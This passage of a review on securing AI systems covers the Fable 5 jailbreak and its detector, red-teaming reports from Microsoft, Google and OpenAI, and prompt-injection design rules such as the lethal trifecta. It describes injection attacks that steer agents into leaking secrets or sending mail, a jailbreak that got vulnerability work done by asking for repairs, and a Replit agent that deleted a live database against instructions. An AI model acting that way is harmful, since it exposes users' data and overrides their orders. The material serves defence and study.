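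Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and advises the Commerce Department on information systems, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. In Moussouris's account, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when they asked it to. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

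Moussouris objects that defenders do this every day. They have to find a flaw, repair it and check that the repair works. A model that can't help with this is worse at defence, and attackers can use other models anyway. On this view, Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without harming the people its safeguards are supposed to protect. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *AI #173* that Anthropic would have to either stop blocking such requests or take away much of Fable's ability to code.

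The assumption that the detectors could separate finding flaws from fixing them proved wrong. Anyone who repairs a flaw has to locate it first, and the repaired code reveals where it was. A filter that blocks requests to find flaws but allows requests to fix them will therefore let through some of what it was meant to stop, however accurately it classifies them.

### Blocking a technique and blocking a class

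Anthropic trained a new detector with the government's involvement. The export controls ended on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Anthropic, the detector blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, and the new detector could reach it while missing most unreported methods. To show that Anthropic had blocked the whole class, testers would have to use adaptive attacks to look for other ways to make Fable 5 find flaws, and report how many worked. Anthropic says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That is more encouraging than the 99% figure, but it is hard to know how much weight to give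 it without details of the attacks.

The repair also had the drawback that Moussouris predicted. Anthropic admits that the new detector flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argues that defence consists of this routine work, and that organisations too small to qualify for Mythos 5 will suffer most. The announcement gave no figure for the extra false alarms, so the size of this harm is unclear. A published list of what Anthropic wants its detectors to do classes fixing simple or known flaws as benign use, which they are not supposed to block. When they do block it, Anthropic regards this as part of a "safety margin", in which it blocks some probably harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones.

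Moussouris and Mowshowitz are probably right that the text of a request alone can't fully separate attack from defence, but safeguards can still be useful. Anthropic's list concentrates on tasks that help attackers much more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, and on flaws that other widely available models can't find. For work that security professionals and criminals both do, Anthropic says the deciding factors are who is asking and whether they have permission. A detector can't determine that from the text, but a company can check a customer's identity before giving them a less restricted model, as already happens with Mythos 5.

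The episode also exposed a disagreement about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone acts on it. Anthropic afterwards published a draft severity scale. Like the scale the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November, it measures capability gained, breadth and ease of use. It also measures how easily an attacker can find the technique. A finding gets the lowest grade, whatever its other scores, if the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools. The finding in Amazon's report took two models offline for more than two weeks, but Anthropic says that older models could do all of it, so it would probably have received the lowest grade on Anthropic's own scale.

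Under this scale, the same jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that affected much of the world's software in 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same answer would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can also become more serious when used on a more capable model. It may yield only textbook material from one model but a new and dangerous flaw from its successor, even if the detector misses the jailbreak equally often on both.

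### A developer's judgement of its own filters

Anthropic has since decided to pause the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its detectors. Its chief executive disclosed the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the reason, that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The delay in that headline is a separate decision to postpone the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

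In June, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Even if that is true, the filters could be inadequate for a stronger model, because each failure does more harm when the model is more capable. Anthropic can reuse its method of building detectors for a new model, but it evidently doesn't assume that the protection will remain adequate.

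A company's opinion of its own defences usually deserves some suspicion, but this one is more credible than most because acting on it delays products that Anthropic could otherwise sell. Amodei has another reason to publicise it, since the essay argues for laws that would slow the whole industry. The pause isn't evidence that anyone has broken the present filters, and outsiders can't judge how far short the filters fall without knowing the standard Anthropic applied.

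## What developers and red-teamers report from practice

Developers know far more about how their products fail than they publish. A few have described how they attack and repair their own systems, and some of the people who do this work have talked to researchers. Both groups have seen systems that outsiders can't examine, but they chose what to disclose, and companies have reasons to present their own testing favourably. Their accounts deserve the most weight when they include figures or inconvenient admissions.

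### Microsoft's hundred products

In 2018, Microsoft set up a team to attack its AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations on models and finished applications.

The team records every case under the same headings: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. In one example, the system is an assistant that summarises email, the actor is a scammer, the technique is a prompt injection, and the weakness is that language models struggle to tell instructions from data. The impact depends on what the scammer makes the assistant show its owner, such as a link that installs malicious software. The actor can also be harmless. In one operation, the team played distressed people seeking help from a chatbot, and the weakness lay in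 the model's training. Recording the weakness separately from the technique helps with repairs, because an attacker can exploit the same weakness again with a different technique.

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons:

1. Start from what the system can do and where people use it. Encoded attacks are a waste of time on a model too weak to read the encoding, and a model that summarises patients' records can do more harm than the same model helping with fiction.
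2. Attackers rarely need gradients. Simple tricks often work just as well, and gradient attacks usually require full access to the model.
3. Red-teaming is different from benchmarking. A benchmark compares models on known harms, while a red team can look for new ones.
4. Automation covers more ground. The team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates attacks, runs them and scores the answers.
5. People are still necessary, for example to judge medical answers or to notice what another culture would find harmful.
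6. Harmful content is common but hard to measure, partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful.
7. Language models amplify old security risks and add new ones.
8. Nobody will ever finish securing AI systems. The practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

In one of the cases, an application that used generative AI to process videos relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the service to request internal resources that outsiders can't normally reach. A better model would have made no difference, because the flaw was in FFmpeg. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg to remove the known flaw. They also moved it to an isolated environment with no network access, which should limit the damage from similar flaws that nobody has found yet.

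Another case did concern the model, which accepted both text and images. It usually refused to help with illegal activities when the team typed the request, but it often complied when the instructions were part of an image. Its safety training had evidently not carried over from text to images, much as refusals in chat often fail to carry over to tool calls. The team also tested Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model with safety training only in English, and found that its refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

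Bullwinkel and colleagues give no success rates and don't report how many products had each weakness. Their lessons are therefore the judgement of experienced people, who picked the cases that illustrate them. Other evidence supports some of the lessons. In Hofer and colleagues' later experiments, for example, gradient attacks did worse than attacks written by a language model. EchoLeak combined a prompt injection with two ordinary software mistakes, which fits the paper's advice to test whole systems. Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft at about the time the paper came out, so Microsoft's knowledge of that lesson had not kept the flaw out of its own product.

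The paper advises developers to assume that a model may output anything, including any private information in its input, once it has read untrusted text. It predicts that layers of defence will make prompt injection manageable without eliminating it, as they did with the buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers exploited widely in the early 2000s. David C also expects prompt injection to be mitigated but not eliminated, though he distrusts comparisons with older flaws.

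### Google's repairs to Gemini

Google DeepMind has published figures from before and after a fix. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who sends the user an email or shares a calendar event to make Gemini pass on a secret from the user's conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker knows neither the secret nor the conversation, so one hostile text has to work on many different users.

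The researchers automated the search for such texts in three ways. In the actor-critic attack, one language model writes attempts and another suggests improvements. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that make a leak more likely. TAP writes many variations in ordinary language and keeps the most promising. In every setting, at least one of the three attacks extracted the secret from Gemini 2.0 with no defences in more than 70% of unseen conversations. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

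For Gemini 2.5, the researchers used successful attacks to generate thousands more. They trained the model on these attacks, paired with responses in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They also used reinforcement learning. Then they reran all three searches on the new model. The table shows how often the best attack of each kind extracted a passport number.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
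|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, mostly because attacks made of random tokens succeeded less often. Attacks in ordinary language remained dangerous, especially through the calendar tool, which the training data didn't cover. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably offset some of the training's benefit, and they had seen earlier that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

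When the researchers replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped at this static test.

In the calendar test, a short warning in the prompt helped far more than the training did. With an instruction not to expose private information, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. But such a warning interferes when users want the agent to share their details with somebody they trust. The researchers also suspect that it would work less well against a more complicated attack than in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one tool call.

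The researchers report that the training caused no noticeable loss of general ability, and point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models in a public ranking. That is reassuring, but the ranking doesn't compare the model with a version that lacked the training. More seriously, they trained and tested the model with the same search methods. They accept that nobody can measure the protection against unknown attacks, and conclude that training alone will not solve the problem. They want developers to combine it with designs such as CaMeL. Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2026 from tests with swarms of agents.

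### OpenAI's repairs to Atlas

OpenAI runs a similar cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to attack the agent. The model can try an attack in a simulator before settling on it, and the simulator returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will stay ahead of them.

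In one attack it found, a hostile email sits in the user's inbox. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, obeys it, and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

When the attacking model finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and looks for fixes outside the agent's model, such as better monitoring. By 22 December 2025, OpenAI had released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users. The company says the attacking model can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and has used strategies that did not appear in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. But OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

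OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and thinks it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI wants people to trust its browser, so it has little to gain from inventing this problem, although admitting it also prepares customers for later failures.

Finding attacks faster helps only if developers can fix the weaknesses at the same pace. The expected failures occurred in 2026, and the weaknesses Zenity reported in Atlas were still there months later.

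OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, and to give it a specific task instead of telling it to deal with the inbox as it sees fit. Ma and colleagues' results in *AutoDojo* support the advice about specific tasks.

### Whether red-teaming deserves its reputation

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all call this work red-teaming, but Microsoft's team mostly describes people probing products, while Google and OpenAI mostly describe software attacking a model or agent. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six public exercises and 104 research papers and found much wider differences. Some experts had six or seven months before a model's release, while crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Testers short of time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Only half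 of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and no organisation disclosed the full cost.

Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision against releasing the model. The developers may have fixed the problems before release, but the public reports often contained too little detail for anyone to check. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

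The same review contains good evidence that red-teaming is worth doing. In all six cases, the red team found harmful behaviour that earlier evaluations by other methods seemed to have missed. One reason is that red teams can adapt to the particular system, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, whereas a benchmark's questions are the same for every system. Microsoft's team, for instance, connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a spoken scam by itself, which a standard set of written questions would not have tested.

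The criticism that red-teaming is theatre applies mainly to what companies claim afterwards. A flaw is worth knowing about however the testers found it. But a company that announces that an exercise found no serious flaws tells the public very little unless it also discloses who did the testing, for how long and with what access.

Developers should probably also publish the instructions they give testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, adapted instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave them all to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five open models. Instructions that named either a broad kind of harm or a very specific one led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm.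 The original instructions were written for people, who may react differently from a model. Even so, two companies could get different results for the same model partly because they briefed their attackers differently.

### Testing the model or the whole system

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most red teams test the model and neglect everything around it. Red-teaming began in military war games and became a way to challenge an organisation's assumptions. They want AI developers to use it that way from the first idea for a product until its retirement. At the start, the red team would ask whether the job needs AI at all and what the system must never do. After release, it would check, for example, whether false alarms are so frequent that staff have stopped noticing real attacks. Before testing how well an email assistant resists hostile messages,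 the team would ask whether the assistant needs to be able to send mail.

The outdated video program and the forged click in Anthropic's browser extension support this criticism, since testing the model alone would have missed them. But the criticism doesn't apply to Microsoft's team, which already attacks whole systems. The proposal is also untested. Majumdar and colleagues concede that it requires organisational changes and tools that haven't been built yet, and that cybersecurity methods may not work as well on systems whose behaviour varies from run to run.

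In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) are more confident about those methods and want AI red teams and conventional security teams to merge. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. None of the papers on conventional teams described an attack on an AI component, and none of those on AI teams described scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software flaws.

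Before testing, conventional red teams agree with the system's owner on which attackers to imitate, what they may touch and how to report their findings. They also have established procedures for warning everyone affected by a flaw. As an example of what can happen without such procedures, Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

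Opponents of the merger argue that AI is too different from ordinary software, and that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software. They add that secure components can form an insecure system. Peters-Gill and colleagues later found this with connected CaMeL agents.

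Conventional red teams usually expect somebody to fix the flaws they find, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Security staff have faced the same problem with Spectre, a family of processor flaws that nobody can fully patch. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording such a weakness as a class and each working attack as an instance of it. For prompt injection, blocking a single hostile email would then close one entry and leave the class open, which is more accurate than marking prompt injection as fixed.

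These criticisms come from a fairly small group of people. Three of them, including Feffer and Sinha, worked on both the 2024 review and the proposal to merge the teams, so the two papers are not independent.

### What red-teamers say about their work

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems to test them, or who work closely with those who do. The interviewees described several managers who wanted the testers to fail, which a company's own account is unlikely to mention.

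Eleven participants said that red-teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four mentioned cases where it started just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive changes and a delayed product. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the defenders should win because that would avoid a lot of trouble. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a paper on a tool for red-teamers, also describes industry red-teaming as competing with product releases for time and attention, so the pressure is probably not limited to these companies.

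Another participant tested weather prediction software. The testers got in through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied data to the AI system. Managers at first liked the team's fake disaster warnings and considered using them for publicity, but later angrily ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it.

Some teams checked only for listed terms. At a social media company, each tester monitored an assigned set of keywords, and the team discussed only those keywords. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received four to five thousand forbidden terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A system could pass this test and still give harmful advice using words not on the list. An engineer at an online retailer explained the motive, saying that the company aimed to be the second-least compliant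 in its industry because regulators would go after the worst.

Managers also steered testers away from known attacks. One told the team to use its imagination because engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. In outside tests, however, publicly known jailbreaks still worked on some models, which is good reason to doubt that claim. Inside knowledge can also narrow the search. One researcher said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines, where the developers have already prepared defences.

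Eleven of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Automated attackers have improved greatly since, so this complaint may be outdated.

Some stories were more encouraging. A team testing a psychological therapy app contacted users who showed signs of distress and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. Several participants also proposed fixes for the faults they found, which at least meant the findings reached people who could act on them.

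These interviews show that such things happen, but not how often. The researchers found participants through social networks and other participants' recommendations. More than half had under a year's experience, and most worked on harmful content rather than prompt injection. They had less reason to flatter their employer than a company has to flatter itself, though a frustrated tester may exaggerate.

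Researchers depend on interviews because companies seldom let them observe the work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) studied 22 practitioners and based its questions on datasets and articles they had published, to try to limit how much they idealised their work from memory. This check is sensible but works only for people who publish. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on existing models, and it covers evaluation in general rather than security.

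Ren and colleagues did not measure what share of the testers' findings led to repairs. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give that figure for Microsoft's hundred products either, though Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves repairs to the product teams.

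## How common patterns are drawn from many separate uses

A product team can use a red team's finding to repair its own product. Developers of other products can learn from the finding only if somebody works out which details matter outside the original case. In EchoLeak, the most important details were that a stranger's text could steer the assistant, and that the assistant had access to private files and a way to send data out. It mattered much less that the assistant was Copilot or that the hostile text arrived by email.

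### The procedure

Finding a pattern of this kind takes four steps:

1. Describe every case in the same fields: the untrusted input, the sensitive data within reach, the possible actions, the point of failure and the fix.
2. Group the cases by cause, ignoring the wording of the attack and the industry.
3. State the condition that the cases in a group share as a rule.
4. Test the rule on cases that played no part in writing it.

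Microsoft's red team uses slightly different headings, but any set of fields will do if it keeps the cause separate from the technique.

Even the first step can go wrong, because news reports are often inaccurate. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to check 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source they could open for each. They corrected 76 of the records, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name, and the sources contradicted another two. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

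Grouping by cause takes judgement, since many incidents have several causes. EchoLeak worked only because three defences failed, including a link filter. When a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues record the one closest to the agent's decision. An engineer who maintains the link filter might reasonably choose another cause and so put EchoLeak in a different group.

Wording is a worse basis for grouping attacks. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, complains that people still mostly document attacks as exact strings of text, although many different phrasings can lead a model to take the same action. McHugh would instead label an attack by what the attacker wants the agent to do, and record separately how the hostile text arrives, how it is hidden and how the result gets back to the attacker. A developer who had recorded only the text of the emails used in EchoLeak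 and ShadowLeak could easily have missed that both attacks depended on an unguarded route for sending data out. PIPETTE's dictionary of strategies automates a similar grouping, but only for attacks on agents in a test environment.

### Three uses with one cause

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue that Willison reviewed, analyses ten uses of language models. Its contributors include researchers at Google, IBM and ETH Zurich. The table describes three of the ten under the same fields.

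| | Email assistant | Coding agent | Furniture shop's customer-service bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Messages and invitations from outsiders | Online documentation and other people's code | Whatever the customer types or pastes |
| Sensitive data | The owner's mail and calendar | Private code and credentials | Customers' orders and personal details |
| Possible actions | Send, move or delete mail | Install packages, run code, publish changes | Cancel orders, file returns, book installations |
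| Point of failure | Hidden text gets the assistant to put private information in a reply | Text in the documentation gets the agent to install a malicious package | A customer gets the bot to return somebody else's order |
| Fix | Choose the actions before reading any mail, and have the owner check drafts | Have a model without tools reduce the documentation to a strictly formatted list of functions | Make the customer log in, and limit the session to their own orders |

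In each of these cases, which come from three industries, text from somebody with no authority to order an action reaches a model that has the power to take it. The hostile texts could look as different as an office memo and a page from a manual. The fixes also differ, but they all limit what the model can do after the text has fooled it.

The common rule is that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on this rule. They count an action as consequential if it harms the system or its surroundings, and they want such harm to be impossible, not just unlikely, once the agent has read untrusted text.

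The rule works for some cases outside the table. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw in an official tool that connects agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The tool could read public bug reports, which anyone can write. It could also read private code and propose changes in public, so a hostile bug report could make an agent publish the private code. Applying the rule would have shown that this design was unsafe before anyone attacked it.

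Other cases show that the rule needs changes. An employer's assistant that ranks job applicants may have no tools, but an applicant can hide instructions in a résumé to rank them first or to reject people from a certain company. The rule could cover this by adding that text from one source may affect only the system's judgement of that source. The forged click in Anthropic's browser extension involved no hostile text, so the rule would also have to cover clicks and anything else an outsider can send. And if a user asks an agent to pay whatever bill has arrived, the rule, read literally, forbids the whole job.

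### A failure with no attacker

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Nobody had attacked the agent, so a rule about untrusted text would not have prevented the loss.

The report of the incident blamed a database that the agent's development work shared with the live website. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by building two copies of a small software project. In one, the project's automated tests used the live database, and in the other they used a temporary one. Everything else was the same. They then gave agents the job of fixing a bug and measured

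effect of the hazard = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. The researchers calculate that the true rate without the shared database could be as high as about 20%, but the difference between the two setups is still large.

The researchers attempted 108 such reconstructions and reproduced the reported harm in 89%. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the blamed cause was absent. These results are much better evidence about causes than a news story, but they can't establish what happened inside the company, because the researchers never saw its logs.

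The obvious fix for the Replit case is to keep the credentials for live systems away from the agent. In experiments, adding a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence also reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas an irrelevant note of the same length left harm at 83% to 98%. But somebody has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and a developer who knows that the tests use the live database could switch them to a different database instead.

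### Six designs that follow the rule

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six patterns for building agents that follow their principle. Each makes the agent less flexible, and most still leave something an attacker can manipulate.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developer didn't foresee | Get a listed action chosen, if the request itself is hostile |
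| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses its actions before reading untrusted data | Actions that depend on what it reads | Alter the contents of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers | Free discussion of the documents | Get their own document misjudged |
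| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, and never reads the text that model handles | Planning in response to the text | Falsify the text being handled |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes its plan as a program, as in CaMeL | Actions that the program didn't provide for | Falsify the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes the answer | Answers that respond to the user's exact wording | Influence the earlier search for information |

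Some patterns fit more of the ten uses than others. The dual LLM pattern appears in five, including the email assistant and the coding agent. Context minimisation suits the customer-service bot and two medical chatbots, where the most likely attacker is the user. For example, if the system deletes a customer's message before the model writes a quote for a car, the customer can't use that message to get a ridiculous discount.

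The researchers think that planning in advance would make the email assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. This seems optimistic, since one of their sample requests is to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The assistant can plan to read the message, search the inbox and reply, but the sender still decides what it searches for. The researchers acknowledge that hidden text could make it look up extra private information and encode that in the reply with characters the owner can't see.

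The coding agent loses more under the safest design. It sees the names and formats of functions in somebody else's software, with each name limited to perhaps 30 characters, but not the explanations or examples that programmers rely on to use unfamiliar software. Asking the programmer to approve each download is less restrictive but easy to defeat, because a hijacked agent can add a reference to a malicious package and wait for the programmer to install it when the program fails to run.

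The customer-service bot could have a detector that rejects questions unrelated to furniture, but a customer can put a permitted and a forbidden question in the same message. Comparing each message with a list of permitted requests is stricter, but it also rejects honest customers whose requests nobody anticipated. The company also worries that customers will get the bot to insult the company and post a screenshot. The bot takes no action when it writes an insult, so the rule about consequential actions must be extended to cover what the bot writes.

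Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that developers can secure agents built for a particular application, but probably can't secure general-purpose agents while both the agents and their defences rely on current kinds of language model. Even better detectors would make mistakes, whereas the developer of a narrow agent can list the actions it needs and rule out the rest. Later results mostly support this conclusion, since fixed-plan agents still complete almost no open-ended work.

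The ten uses are a weaker test of the patterns than they may appear, because the researchers chose the uses themselves and reasoned about how each design would behave, without measuring attack success rates. They recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to be enough for every use and attacker.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta is a simpler rule that a user can apply without redesigning anything. A theft like EchoLeak requires private data, hostile text and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them prevents it.

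Willison drew the rule from cases he had collected. His post lists 17 between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. Developers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data left. They can't do this for people who assemble their own agents from tools made by different companies. Each tool may be safe alone, but a user who connects one that reads email to one that opens web pages creates the dangerous combination.

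The trifecta is about stolen data, so an agent could avoid it and still delete an inbox on a stranger's orders. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the conditions to cover this. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
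- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, which normally means that a person approves its actions.

Meta gives three ways to make an email assistant comply: reading mail only from trusted senders (B and C), working without private data (A and C), or sending mail only to trusted recipients or after the owner has checked the draft (A and B). For a coding agent with access to a company's live systems, Meta chooses B and C and filters what the agent reads by author. The customer-service bot is harder to classify. It reads customers' messages, has access to orders and can cancel them, so it seems to have all three properties. If each session can reach only the customer's own orders, a hostile customer gains little, but text that someone else tricked the customer into pasting could still do damage.

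Some people find the rule too strict. Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents anytime soon?*, thinks people don't yet appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. Meta concedes that the rule will fit poorly with some uses people badly want, such as background agents, for which asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. The rule does let an agent change its combination of properties partway through a session. For example, an agent can search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files.

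The rule can also be too loose. Meta's diagram, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes, labels every pair of properties "Safe". But an agent with only A and C could read a hostile post and publish abuse under its owner's name. In its own text, Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and lists mistakes by the agent, excessive privileges and false information among the problems that remain.

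Each of the other pairs depends on something that can fail. An agent that reads only messages from trusted senders can still be attacked by a dishonest colleague. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections, notes that insiders and wrongly labelled sources get past rules based on where information came from, which leaves the decision to a detector. An agent that asks for approval depends on the user's attention. Evoke Security (2025), which sells security products, objects that this puts the burden on the user, "which we know fails". Meta also mentions users who confirm a warning without thinking.

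The trifecta and the Rule of Two are coarse because they apply to a whole agent or session. Designs that track each piece of data, such as CaMeL, can safely let an agent have all three properties for some jobs. But checking three properties takes an afternoon, while writing policies for every tool can be a substantial project. A developer could sensibly start with the Rule of Two and use the more demanding designs for agents that need all three properties to do their jobs.

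### Shared catalogues of attacks

Several organisations collect examples of attacks so that developers don't have to rely only on their own experience. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, which sorts attacks into tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and techniques (how). In September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (*Updates*, 2025). The case studies come from real attacks and realistic red-team exercises, and anyone can submit an incident.

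ATLAS has grown quickly since. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. Since 2025 it has also labelled techniques by the evidence for them: "feasible" if they have worked in research, "demonstrated" if they have worked on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used them in a real incident. A developer with little time can start with the "realized" techniques, although this would leave out any that attackers haven't tried yet or haven't been caught using.

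MITRE has also used ATLAS to look for what separate incidents have in common. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, February 2026) describes how a team mapped several incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for "chokepoints", techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these should interrupt several attacks. The method follows the steps above, but all the incidents involved one product, so the chokepoints may differ in others.

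OWASP, the nonprofit that also publishes the guide to SQL injection, ranks risks instead of listing techniques. It has one top ten for applications that contain a language model and another for agents. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the agent list, which was first published in December 2025. Both lists rely heavily on expert judgement. For the 2026 edition of the language-model list, ReversingLabs reports, OWASP also examined records of 7,714 incidents, mostly from public vulnerability databases. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

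Experts voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clear cases reach the databases. That may be true, but there could also be few recorded cases because attackers prefer easier methods or victims never notice. The incident data can't count against the vote if a high count is taken as proof that a risk is serious and a low count is put down to companies' efforts to stop it.

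Misinformation had the opposite result, ranking low in the vote and high in the incidents, and it finished seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) suggests that many teams still think of a wrong answer as something a user reads, when an agent may now act on it.

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, draws on the research literature to define kinds of attack by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. This makes it better for writing a threat model than for learning what happened to other companies. The catalogues overlap, and the 2026 OWASP list has an appendix mapping its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and two from NIST. The mapping saves work for a company that has to report under several frameworks, but it adds no evidence about the risks.

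Vocabulary remains a problem outside these catalogues. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) found that more than 20 public collections of prompt injections describe them in incompatible terms. Some sort attacks by how they arrive and others by what the attacker wants. After mapping thousands of examples onto one taxonomy, the paper found that widely used agent tests cover only part of the range, and that adaptive attackers favour methods those tests under-represent. A defence can therefore do well on every entry in a popular test without being tested against the attacks it is most likely to face.

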